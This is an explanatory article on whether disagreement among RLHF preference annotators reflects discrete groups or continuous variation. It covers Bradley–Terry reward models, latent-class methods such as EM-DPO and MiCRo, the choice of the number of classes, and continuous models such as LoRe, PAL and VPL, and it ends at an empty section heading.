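# Whether disagreement among preference annotators forms discrete groups or continuous variation

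## Preference labels and the possible sources of disagreement

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human judgements of quality. An annotator reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. Developers gather many thousands of these labels, fit a reward model that predicts them, and train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

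Annotators who read the same two responses often disagree about which is better. They may fall into a few distinct groups, each with its own preferences, or they may differ only by degrees, as people do in height. It's also possible that the lasting differences between them are small, and that much of the disagreement would change if the same people labelled the same pairs again a week later. A developer who thinks the groups are distinct might train one reward model for each. This is harder to justify if the groups are arbitrary divisions of a continuum, and pointless if the labels are mostly noise.

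### From a choice to a reward

Annotators can usually do more than choose between two responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for response A, through a tie, to a strong preference for response B. Some early projects used eight points. A scale with an even number of points has no option for a tie, so annotators must favour one response even when they have no preference. Developers often then reduce the answer to a binary record of which response won, discarding the strength of the preference. The winner may also be a bad response, since an annotator comparing two wrong answers picks the less bad one.

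To build a reward model, developers take a language model and add a small output layer that turns a request and a response into a single number, the reward. They also need a rule that links rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952:

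P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula gives 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 labels in 100 will favour A. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because only the gap between them matters. Fitting starts from the labels and finds the gap that makes them most probable. If 73 annotators in 100 chose A, that gap is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. In practice, the developer minimises the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the annotator's label. With a gap of 1, −log P is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B. If the labels split 50–50, the best gap is zero.

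Neither reward in the formula depends on the annotator, so the 27 labels for B count as random departures from a ranking that all annotators share.

Reward models of this type are still widely used. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports training them on human labels alongside generative reward models, which are newer and write a critique of a response before scoring it. Developers also use AI-generated labels, and according to Lambert, the balance of human and AI labels used to train the latest chatbots is not public.

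### Four sources of disagreement

Even experts often disagree. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. They agreed more often about law and science than about the arts and daily life.

Some of this disagreement is error in a broad sense, such as slips, fatigue, or a view too weak to survive until the next day. The obvious check is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, ten people came back after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they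 had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, and a second answer of "about the same" counts as a change, so at most 32% of the answers were outright reversals. Still, these people agreed with themselves about as often as the experts agreed with one another. The tasks are too different to subtract one figure from the other. Within a single study, though, that subtraction isolates persistent disagreement, which comes from stable differences between people and returns when they label again.

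A second source of disagreement is an underspecified request. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about Malaysia's independence. One annotator may prefer the answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaysia came into being. Both answers are right under some reading of the question. In the same study, 20 Malaysians marked responses as acceptable or not, with three participants and three responses for each prompt. In 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. This may show mainly that people find most responses acceptable, rather than that the prompts have several legitimate readings. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. A forced choice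 between acceptable responses can therefore hide a lot of indifference.

Annotators can also disagree about a response's style, such as its length, headings, tone or technical depth. The last source of disagreement is stable differences between annotators, which overlap with the other sources. Two people who disagree about a long answer may have fixed and opposite tastes in length, or one of them may have been in a hurry. An ambiguous question can also produce stable disagreement if some people habitually read such questions one way.

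### The taxonomy of Zhang and colleagues

Around 2024, the standard practice was to take a majority vote among annotators and treat the losing labels as noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) instead examined the individual labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between the scores served as the preference, for about 12,000 pairs. The original public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues included them.

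*Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?* calls a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them chose a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The researchers read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories within four classes.

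| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
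| Refusals | One refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate output and mistakes | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over one pair can have several causes. The "errors" in the last row are faults in the responses, which some annotators miss or forgive, not mistakes by the annotators. In a typical verbosity case, the question is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response goes through the factors in 356 words, and the other answers in 53 words that it depends on the person.

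Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement comes from individual predilections rather than annotator error, with more than 75% of it influenced by factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified request. The finding did much to discredit the idea that dissenting labels are simply mistakes, but it doesn't establish that annotators have consistent predilections, because the researchers classified pairs of responses. A difference in length is a plausible reason for disagreement about a pair, but it doesn't show whether the annotators who chose the shorter response would do so again, or would choose short responses elsewhere. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) later made this distinction explicit. It sorts sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors, and separately marks variation as systematic or random, since a model can learn only the systematic part.

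### One split, three explanations

Suppose 100 annotators judge the two necklace responses and 50 choose each. The annotators might form two equal groups with firm preferences, one for brevity and one for detail. They might instead be spread evenly along a scale from a strong preference for brevity to a strong preference for detail, with many leaning only mildly one way. Or they might all be indifferent and pick at random because the interface requires a choice.

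The Bradley–Terry formula can express all three populations if each annotator has their own reward gap. In the two camps, half the annotators have a gap of +4 and the rest have a gap of −4, so each person picks their favoured response 98% of the time. In the even spread, the gaps run uniformly from −4 to +4. Under indifference, every gap is zero. All three populations produce a 50–50 split, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of single, anonymous labels can distinguish them.

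Having annotators label the pair twice helps distinguish the populations. If the two answers are independent given a person's gap, people in the two camps repeat their choice 96% of the time, people in the even spread 76%, and indifferent people 50%. Repeated labels therefore reveal indifference, but they are much less useful for distinguishing camps from a spread, because the camps' members may be less certain. Two camps whose members pick their favoured response 86% of the time would also repeat their choice 76% of the time. To tell such camps from a spread, a researcher has to look at how the same people answer many different pairs.

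### What a class and a dimension assume

Imagine that each annotator judges twenty pairs, and that every pair sets a long response against a short one. A latent class is an unobserved group whose members share one set of choice probabilities. With K classes, the probability of a whole string of answers is

P(answers) = Σ_k π_k × Π_j P(answer to pair j | class k)

where π_k is the share of annotators in class k. The product encodes an assumption of independence: once the class is known, a person's answer to one pair carries no further information about their answer to another. Fang and colleagues' survey gives the Bradley–Terry version, in which each class has its own rewards and the overall choice probability is a weighted average over the classes.

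A dimension replaces the class with a position θ on a continuous scale. A common form is

P(long response on pair j | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_j θ − b_j)))

where a_j measures how strongly pair j depends on the trait and b_j how attractive the short response is to everybody. The independence assumption stays, now conditional on θ.

The latent class and dimensional models make different predictions about annotators with similar preferences. Suppose a class picks the long response 90% of the time, and two of its members picked it 19 and 16 times out of twenty. If the latent class model is right, the difference between them is due to chance, and both have a 90% probability of picking the long response in the twenty-first pair. If a dimensional model is right, the first person probably sits further along the scale, and the predictions should differ. A latent class model also allows any combination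 of tastes within a class, such as liking long answers, disliking headings and tolerating refusals, whereas a single dimension has to explain all of those tastes by one position per person. Adding dimensions relaxes that constraint but means more parameters to estimate.

If the classes are real, there is a correct place to divide people, and a researcher can try to find it. If people vary continuously, any cut-off is a convention that needs a justification from outside the trait, as *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* explains for psychiatric traits. A clustering algorithm may return clusters in either case.

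Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2016) argue in *Kinds versus continua*, a review of psychometric models, that the discrete and continuous hypotheses can both be true, and that they are not the only possibilities. Some models allow differences of degree within each class. Mixed membership models describe each person as a weighted blend of several types.

### Two datasets with many labels per person

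Any of these models needs annotators whom researchers can follow from one label to the next. Two public datasets provide that.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in November and December 2023. They included census-matched samples from the United Kingdom and the United States. Each annotator filled in a survey about themselves and then held about six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models replied to the opening message. The annotator rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies per turn. The researchers instructed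 the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not affect the ratings, so PRISM provides little evidence about verbosity, the most common cause of disagreement in the taxonomy above.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built the larger Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In conversations of two to four turns, annotators picked the best of four responses at each turn. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. For the opening turn, the researchers had a model write three contrasting responses together and added one ordinary response. These options divide annotators more than everyday chatbot output would, so the amount of disagreement in the dataset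 partly reflects how the responses were generated.

The datasets also differ in how many annotators judged the same responses. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has one annotator, which rules out directly comparing two people's verdicts on the same responses. Community Alignment mixed annotators' own prompts with preset ones, and at least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of its prompts.

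## The case for discrete groups

People often learn many judgements together from a religion, a legal system or a profession, so its members may agree on questions that otherwise have little in common. Someone who follows a religious law might object both to a recipe that uses pork and to a contract for lending money to a relative at interest. A preference for some quality of the text, such as brevity or warmth, would not explain both objections. If many annotators learned their judgements this way, latent classes may describe them better than a single scale. Membership is also often all or nothing, as with citizenship, which is a reason to expect gaps between groups.

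Groups with opposite tastes can also be the worst case for a single reward model. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two annotators who compare cups of coffee at different temperatures. One likes iced coffee and the other likes it hot, and the dataset doesn't record who made which choice. A model trained as if one person had made all the choices learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoys. That compromise would suit most people if their favourite temperatures were in the middle. The researchers found the same effect with simulated annotators who preferred short or long sentences, whose choices trained a model to write many medium-length ones. They separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made each choice, but the same method failed on the sentences.

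A short list of groups also makes oversight easier. A developer can name each group, check how well a chatbot serves it, and decide how much weight to give its preferences, for instance by limiting the loss of the worst-served group. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing each learned reward function on safety datasets and switching off any that gives high scores to responses the safety annotators rejected. This is feasible with ten reward functions, but hardly feasible with a separate one for each of a million users.

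### One reward function per class

The latent class model puts this view into a form that a developer can fit to labels. Each of the K classes, with its share π_k of the annotators, now has its own reward function, r_k(x, y), which scores response y to request x. If annotator i chooses response w_j over response l_j in pair j, the probability of that person's whole set of labels is

L_i = Σ_k π_k × Π_j σ(r_k(x_j, w_j) − r_k(x_j, l_j))

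where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting means finding the shares and reward functions that maximise the sum of log L_i over all annotators.

In this formula, the product over labels sits inside the sum over classes, so each person stays in one class throughout, and each of their labels is evidence of which class that is. If the sum were inside the product, a person's class could change from one label to the next.

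### The EM-DPO algorithm

This likelihood is hard to maximise in one go because the best reward functions depend on who belongs to which class, and the best assignment of people to classes depends on the reward functions. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm therefore alternates between updating the reward functions and updating the class assignments. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies EM to chatbots in a method called EM-DPO.

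Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the labels. The trained chatbot then implies a reward:

r_k(x, y) = β log(p_k(y | x) / p_0(y | x))

Here p_0 is the probability that the original language model writes response y, p_k is the probability after training for class k, and β is a constant, 0.1 in these experiments. A response has a high reward if training made it more likely. EM-DPO then works as follows:

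1. **Start.** Make K copies of the language model and give every class the same share, 1/K. The copies have to differ somehow, or every annotator would fit them all equally well, so the researchers begin with a rough grouping from K-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
2. **Expectation step.** For each annotator, multiply the share of each class by the probability that a member of that class would give all of this person's labels. Divide each result by the total over the classes. This gives γ_ik, the probability that annotator i belongs to class k.
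3. **Maximisation step.** Set each class's share to the average of γ_ik over all annotators. Retrain copy k on everyone's labels, giving those of annotator i the weight γ_ik.
4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3. The researchers ran five rounds, with a language model of 7 billion parameters.

The result is K chatbots and, for each annotator, a probability of belonging to each class. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that this result can depend on the initial grouping. The expectation step also assumes that requests reach annotators at random. But in PRISM, annotators wrote their own requests, so the subjects a person chose might be evidence of their class.

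### A worked example

Suppose class 1 has 40% of the annotators, who usually prefer responses that respect a certain religious law. Class 2 has the other 60%, who care less about it. An annotator judges five pairs of responses. In each of the first four, only one response respects the law, and the fifth pair is about repairing a bicycle. The table shows how likely a member of each class would be to make each of this annotator's choices.

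| Subject | Annotator's choice | Probability in class 1 | Probability in class 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Respects the law | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Loan | Respects the law | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Work on a holy day | Ignores the law | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 |
| Inheritance | Respects the law | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Bicycle repair | More detailed response | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

Multiplying down the columns gives 0.1037 for class 1 and 0.0288 for class 2. Multiplying these by the class shares gives 0.4 × 0.1037 = 0.0415 and 0.6 × 0.0288 = 0.0173. The probability that the annotator belongs to class 1 is therefore 0.0415 / (0.0415 + 0.0173), or 71%, up from 40% before any labels. The bicycle pair did not affect this result, because both classes were equally likely to make that choice.

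In the maximisation step, this person's labels have a weight of 0.71 towards the class 1 chatbot and 0.29 towards the class 2 chatbot. If there were only two other annotators, with class 1 probabilities of 0.20 and 0.35, the new share of class 1 would be the average of the three probabilities, 0.42.

Twenty labels in the same pattern would raise the 71% to 99%. That certainty is not evidence that the classes exist, because each label multiplies the odds. With enough labels, almost anyone who is a little closer to one class than the other will have a probability near 100% of belonging to it, even in a population that varies continuously.

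### What EM-DPO achieved on simulated annotators

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO only on simulated annotators. For one experiment, they used opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,500 annotators, who each answered 32 questions. In the Mexican poll, 84% of respondents supported using the army against drug traffickers, so each simulated Mexican had an 84% chance of giving that answer, whatever their other answers were. Each country is therefore a perfect latent class, because its simulated annotators differ from one another only by chance, whereas real Mexicans differ in lasting ways.

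Even so, the gain in accuracy was small. For each country, the researchers used whichever of the EM-DPO chatbots did best on that country's test data. Averaged over the four countries, these chatbots identified the chosen answer 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% for a single chatbot and 74.0% for chatbots trained with the countries known. The average gap in reward between chosen and rejected answers grew more, from 1.03 with a single chatbot to 1.38 with EM-DPO, which was also higher than the 1.11 for chatbots trained with the countries known. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found structure within the countries, but the simulation included none, so the larger gap more likely reflects greater confidence in much the same predictions.

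In a second experiment, the simulated annotators had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each made a single choice between phrases that describe character traits. EM-DPO predicted the choices of the opposite personalities 52% and 55% of the time when there were two phrases to choose from. This was hardly better than chance, because opposite tastes cancel out in single pairwise choices. With three phrases, it predicted 58% correctly for both. Chatbots trained with the annotators' personalities known reached 76% and 77%.

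### MiCRo and classes of judgements

In MiCRo, the weight of each class depends on the request:

P(w preferred to l | x) = Σ_k π_k(x) × σ(r_k(x, w) − r_k(x, l))

One reward function can therefore get most of the weight when the request is for a joke, and another when it is a chemistry question. Shen and colleagues froze an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters and added K small output layers (heads), one per reward function. Another small network, the router, sets each head's weight based on the request. They trained the heads and router together on the labels, with a penalty that kept the router from relying on a single head. They then retrained the router alone on 50 examples per criterion. In these examples, the request came with a description of what the user wanted, such as clear instructions.

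The labels came from two datasets in which each response has ratings on several criteria. HelpSteer2 has five, including helpfulness and verbosity, and RPR has nine, including humour and scientific rigour. For each criterion, the researchers counted the response with the higher rating as the winner. They mixed the pairs without recording which criterion had decided each one. The table shows how often each model picked the winner, averaged over the criteria.

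| Model | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| MiCRo, best head for each criterion | 81.1% | 92.1% |
| MiCRo, router with the user's wishes stated | 78.3% | 82.2% |

The scores in the middle row are inflated because the researchers chose the best head for each criterion by its score on the test data. The last row is closer to actual use and shows gains of 2 and 16 percentage points. Some of that gain comes from information about what the user wanted, which the single reward function didn't have.

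These results concern the criteria behind individual labels, not kinds of people. MiCRo's formula applies to one label at a time, and the training data don't identify the annotators. The same person could judge one pair by humour and the next by rigour, and the two labels would fall into different classes. Shen and colleagues created the disagreement themselves by switching criteria. Their experiment shows that a mixture model can recover several criteria from mixed labels, which it could do even if all annotators had identical preferences.

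### Choosing K

Neither method determines K by itself. A common approach is to fit the model with one class, then two, then three, and keep the version that gives the highest probability to labels left out of the fitting. Information criteria avoid the need to leave labels out. They penalise a model for its number of parameters instead:

AIC = −2ℓ + 2ν

BIC = −2ℓ + ν log n

Here ℓ is the highest log-likelihood the model can reach, ν the number of parameters and n the number of annotators. Analysts choose the model with the lowest score. An extra parameter lowers the Akaike information criterion (AIC) only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. With 1,000 annotators, log n is 6.9, so an extra parameter lowers the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than half of that, or about 3.5.

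If one of the candidate models is true, BIC will, under certain conditions, find the right K given enough data, whereas AIC tends to choose too many classes. But real data seldom match any candidate exactly, and Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, warn that on real data BIC often chooses a large K too, sometimes the largest considered. The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) adds a penalty for uncertainty about which class each annotator belongs to. According to *Model-based Clustering* (2018), ICL is designed to find well-separated clusters and so avoids overestimating their number.

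These penalties are useless for models as large as those in EM-DPO, where each class has its own 7 billion parameters. A second class would add 14 billion to the AIC. With 48,000 pairwise labels, −2ℓ is about 67,000 even for a model that guesses at random, so no improvement in fit could offset that increase. Developers therefore choose K by testing models on validation data.

Tuning K finds a value that works well, which need not be the number of groups. In both of Chidambaram and colleagues' experiments, the gap in reward peaked at K = 4 or barely grew beyond it, and accuracy showed no trend. The first experiment had four countries, but the second had only three personalities. Shen and colleagues found that too few heads hurt MiCRo's accuracy and that extra heads did little harm. They used ten heads for RPR, but the heads' scores by criterion show only about three patterns. Six heads did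 well on humour and storytelling and badly on clarity, rigour and factual accuracy. Three had the reverse pattern, and one did well on both humour and accuracy.

### From K classes to K kinds of people

Several classes predicting labels better than one reward function can suggest that there are several kinds of annotator, but the evidence is sometimes very weak. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) divided 21 real annotators into two clusters. The clusters' reward models had accuracies of 53.2% and 52.7%, compared with 52.1% for a single reward model. They didn't check whether a random division would have done as well.

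But even a large and reliable improvement wouldn't justify the conclusion, because a mixture of classes also beats a single reward function when people vary continuously. In the necklace example, tastes are spread evenly, but annotators who label the pair twice repeat their choice as often as they would if they formed two equal camps whose members pick their favoured response 86% of the time. A model with those two classes therefore gives the correct probabilities for the four possible sequences of answers, which are 38% for each of the two in which the answers match and 12% for each of the other two. A single reward function does best by assigning equal rewards to the two responses, which gives each sequence a probability of 25%.

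With 1,000 annotators, adding a second class raises the log-likelihood by about 141, while BIC requires a rise of only 7 for the two extra parameters. BIC therefore strongly favours two classes even though the population has no discrete classes. A test on new annotators would also favour two classes, because the two-class model's predictions are correct. If each annotator labelled the pair five times, two classes might no longer be enough, but three could match any continuous spread exactly.

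A statistician can let the distribution of tastes take any shape, including a smooth curve, and look for the one that makes the data most probable. *The Geometry of Mixture Likelihoods* (Lindsay, 1983) proves that, under quite general conditions, there is a best-fitting distribution made of separate points, with no more points than distinct observations. The points appear even if the true distribution is smooth, and *Fast nonparametric near-maximum likelihood estimation of a mixing density* (Chae, Martin and Walker, 2017) notes that they can then be hard to interpret.

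Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved that if the assumed form of the components is even slightly wrong, a Bayesian model's estimate of K, the number of components, grows without limit as data accumulate. They also showed this with gene-expression measurements. With a fixed number of binary labels per person, the growth must eventually stop, but the maximum depends on how many labels each person gives. The result matters even if real groups exist. Members of a religious community may differ in how strictly they observe its law, and a model that assumes identical preferences within a class would split that community into several classes.

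In some fields, the true number of groups exists independently of the model. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) gives the example of an electrode that records several neurons at once. Religion or nationality could provide a similar check for annotators. If a model fitted only to the labels produced classes that closely matched annotators' religions, that would be much stronger evidence for groups than a gain in accuracy.

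Economists who model consumer choices have long known about this ambiguity. Greene, in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, gives two readings of latent classes: a real division of the population, or a discrete approximation to a continuous distribution. The approximation has the advantage that the analyst doesn't have to assume a particular distribution of tastes, which is why Greene and Hensher (2003) recommend latent classes in *A latent class model for discrete choice analysis*. Chidambaram and colleagues defend their own classes similarly, conceding that real preferences "most likely lie on a continuous spectrum".

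Models with discrete groups and models with continuous variation can both beat a single reward function, so evidence for groups has to come from comparing the two. Andrews, Ansari and Currim did this in 2002 with models of consumers' product ratings. *An Empirical Comparison of Logit Choice Models with Discrete versus Continuous Representations* reports that in their study the two approaches predicted new ratings equally well, and the continuous models fitted the existing data better.

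## The case for continuous variation

Two annotators can value the same things in a response and still disagree about which response is better. Most people prefer short answers, and most also want an answer to mention the risks, but every warning makes it longer. People differ by degree in how much extra length they will accept for a given amount of caution. On this view, annotators share a short list of considerations, such as brevity, caution, warmth and respect for tradition, and differ in how much weight they give each one.

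One reason to expect these weights to vary without gaps is that many small influences may shape each one. A taste for short answers, for example, might depend on someone's reading speed, job, patience and phone. When many small influences add up, most people end up near the middle and few at the extremes, as with height. Separate groups form only if something keeps people out of the middle, and even a religion may not do that if its members vary in strictness. Sorting people into types also quickly becomes unwieldy. Ten considerations with three possible levels of weight each would give 59,049 types, while ten numbers are enough to describe any one person.

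*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) argues against sorting users by demographics or personality because this can overlook differences within each group. That is a good argument against groups that researchers choose in advance, but a weaker one against latent classes, which are inferred from the labels.

The continuous view is least convincing when annotators follow rules. An annotator who would reject any recipe with pork, however clear and friendly, isn't trading one quality against another. A model of trade-offs can only approximate this behavior by giving pork a very large negative weight.

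### A weighted sum of basis rewards

The simplest model gives annotator i the reward

r_i(x, y) = Σ_k w_ik × φ_k(x, y)

where each φ_k is a basis reward, a function that scores response y to request x on one consideration. All annotators share the K basis rewards, and w_ik is the weight that annotator i puts on the k-th. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns rewards into choices as before:

P(i prefers A to B) = σ(Σ_k w_ik × (φ_k(x, A) − φ_k(x, B)))

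LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, represents each person's preferences as a weighted sum of shared basis rewards. So do PReF, introduced in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), and the reward-feature models in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025). These methods learn the basis rewards and the weights together from labels that record who made each choice, so nobody has to specify the basis rewards in advance. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict which films a person will like from a mostly empty table of ratings.

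In LoRe's experiments, an existing reward model converts each request and response into 4,096 numbers, and each basis reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. For a new user, the basis rewards stay fixed and only the K weights need fitting, so a few labels may be enough. Barreto and colleagues fit these K weights by ordinary logistic regression. PReF also selects the pairs to show the new user that would most reduce its uncertainty. In one test, 15 labels on selected pairs matched the result of more than 40 labels on random pairs.

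LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, while PReF and reward-feature models allow any weights. A user who dislikes warmth can have a negative weight on it in PReF, but LoRe needs a separate basis reward for coldness. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this limitation on simulated users in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*.

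### Two basis rewards and three users

Suppose the basis rewards are brevity and warmth. Response A scores 3 points higher than response B on brevity but 2 points lower on warmth. Ana weights brevity at 0.8 and warmth at 0.2, so her reward gap between A and B is 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 2, and she picks A 88% of the time.

| User | Weight on brevity | Weight on warmth | Picks A over B | Picks C over D |
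|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.2 | 88% | 55% |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 27% |
| Cleo | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27% | 10% |

Based on the first pair, Ana and Ben like short answers and Cleo does not, but based on the second, Ben belongs with Cleo. The dividing line is a brevity weight of 0.4 in the first pair and 0.75 in the second, and it would be different for other pairs. Giving Ben his own class would solve this problem, but then a user with a brevity weight of 0.65 would need another class.

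Describing Ben as a blend of two tastes is also partly a choice because, as Shenfeld and colleagues point out, the factorisation is not unique. If we replace brevity and warmth with two new basis rewards, their average and half their difference, Ana's weights become 1 and 0.6, Ben's 1 and 0, and Cleo's 1 and −0.6. Every prediction stays the same, but Ben's reward now depends on only the first basis reward. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it rules out this particular rewriting.

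### An ideal point

If a basis reward simply measures brevity, anyone with a positive weight on it will like a one-word answer best, other things being equal. Real tastes often have a peak. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a model for such tastes in 1950, in which each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option lies closer to it. PAL, which Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, first described, applies this to AI responses:

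r_i(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_i)‖²

Here a_i is the ideal point of user i, and f is a learned function that places responses in a space where similar ones lie close together. The reward for a response falls with its squared distance from the ideal point.

If length is the only dimension, measured in hundreds of words, a user whose ideal is 150 words is 0.5 units from a response of 200 words, 1 unit from one of 50 words and 2.5 units from one of 400 words. With the logistic function, the user prefers 200 words to 50 with probability σ(1² − 0.5²) = 68%, and 200 words to 400 with probability σ(2.5² − 0.5²), which is over 99%.

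The difference between this and a weighted sum is smaller than it looks. For responses of length A and B and an ideal length of a, the reward gap is

(B − a)² − (A − a)² = (B² − A²) + 2a × (A − B)

The first part is the same for everyone. In the second part, each person's ideal length acts as a weight on the difference in length. More generally, if f is linear, PAL is a weighted sum plus a shared term. Bose and colleagues show that a second version of PAL, which lets the ideal depend on the request, is a special case of their formula.

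### Prototypes and mixed membership

Estimating a separate ideal point for every user from scratch would take too many labels. PAL therefore builds each one from K shared prototypes p_k:

a_i = Σ_k w_ik × p_k, with every w_ik ≥ 0 and Σ_k w_ik = 1

With prototypes at 100 and 300 words, the user who likes 150 words has weights of 0.75 and 0.25. This is a mixed membership model, which lies between latent classes and unrestricted continuous variation. With three prototypes, the possible users fill a triangle. A user at a corner has all their weight on one prototype, like a member of a latent class, while users in the interior combine prototypes in proportions that vary continuously. LoRe constrains its weights in the same way, so its possible users fill the same kind of shape. Neither method assumes that users cluster near the corners or that they spread out.

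A weight in PAL describes how an annotator's preferences are blended, not how likely the annotator is to belong to a class. In the earlier example of religious law, more labels raised an annotator's probability of being in class 1 from 71% to 99%. If the annotator were instead a blend with a weight of 0.71, more labels would only make the estimate of that weight more precise.

No permitted weighting of the prototypes at 100 and 300 words can represent a user who wants 50 words. The nearest available ideal is 100. The published version of *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this problem for new users and suggests learning more prototypes as such users arrive. People with unusual tastes are the most likely to fall outside the prototypes, because a sample of annotators will often include nobody like them.

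### A latent variable inferred from labels

Variational preference learning (VPL) drops the weighted sum. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each user by a short list of numbers, z, and train a neural network to compute a reward r(x, y, z) from the request, the response and z:

P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z))

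Nobody observes z, so a second network, the encoder, reads some of the user's labels and returns a normal distribution q(z) with a mean and a variance for each number. Training maximises

E_q[log P(labels | z)] − β × KL(q(z) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is higher when z helps predict the user's choices. The second is a penalty, scaled by β, that grows as q(z) moves away from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero). When a user's labels carry little information, q(z) therefore stays close to that distribution.

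A model that draws z from a bell curve can still represent discrete groups, because the reward network can respond to z in any way. For example, it could favour long responses whenever z is positive and short ones whenever z is negative, which would produce two groups. In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues used simulated users with two or four built-in types. When they plotted z for two of these types, the users formed two clusters.

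VPL can also merge distinct types of users into a single cloud, so such a cloud is weak evidence for a continuum. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL sometimes ignores z and acts as a single reward model. All the users merged into one cloud in their tests with two and four built-in types. On an easier dataset about pets, this happened with a language model of 8 billion parameters but not with one of 3 billion. To prevent it, Kim and Kim pair each annotator with an artificial one whose labels are all reversed, and train the encoder to give the two opposite means.

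### Uncertainty about a user's weights

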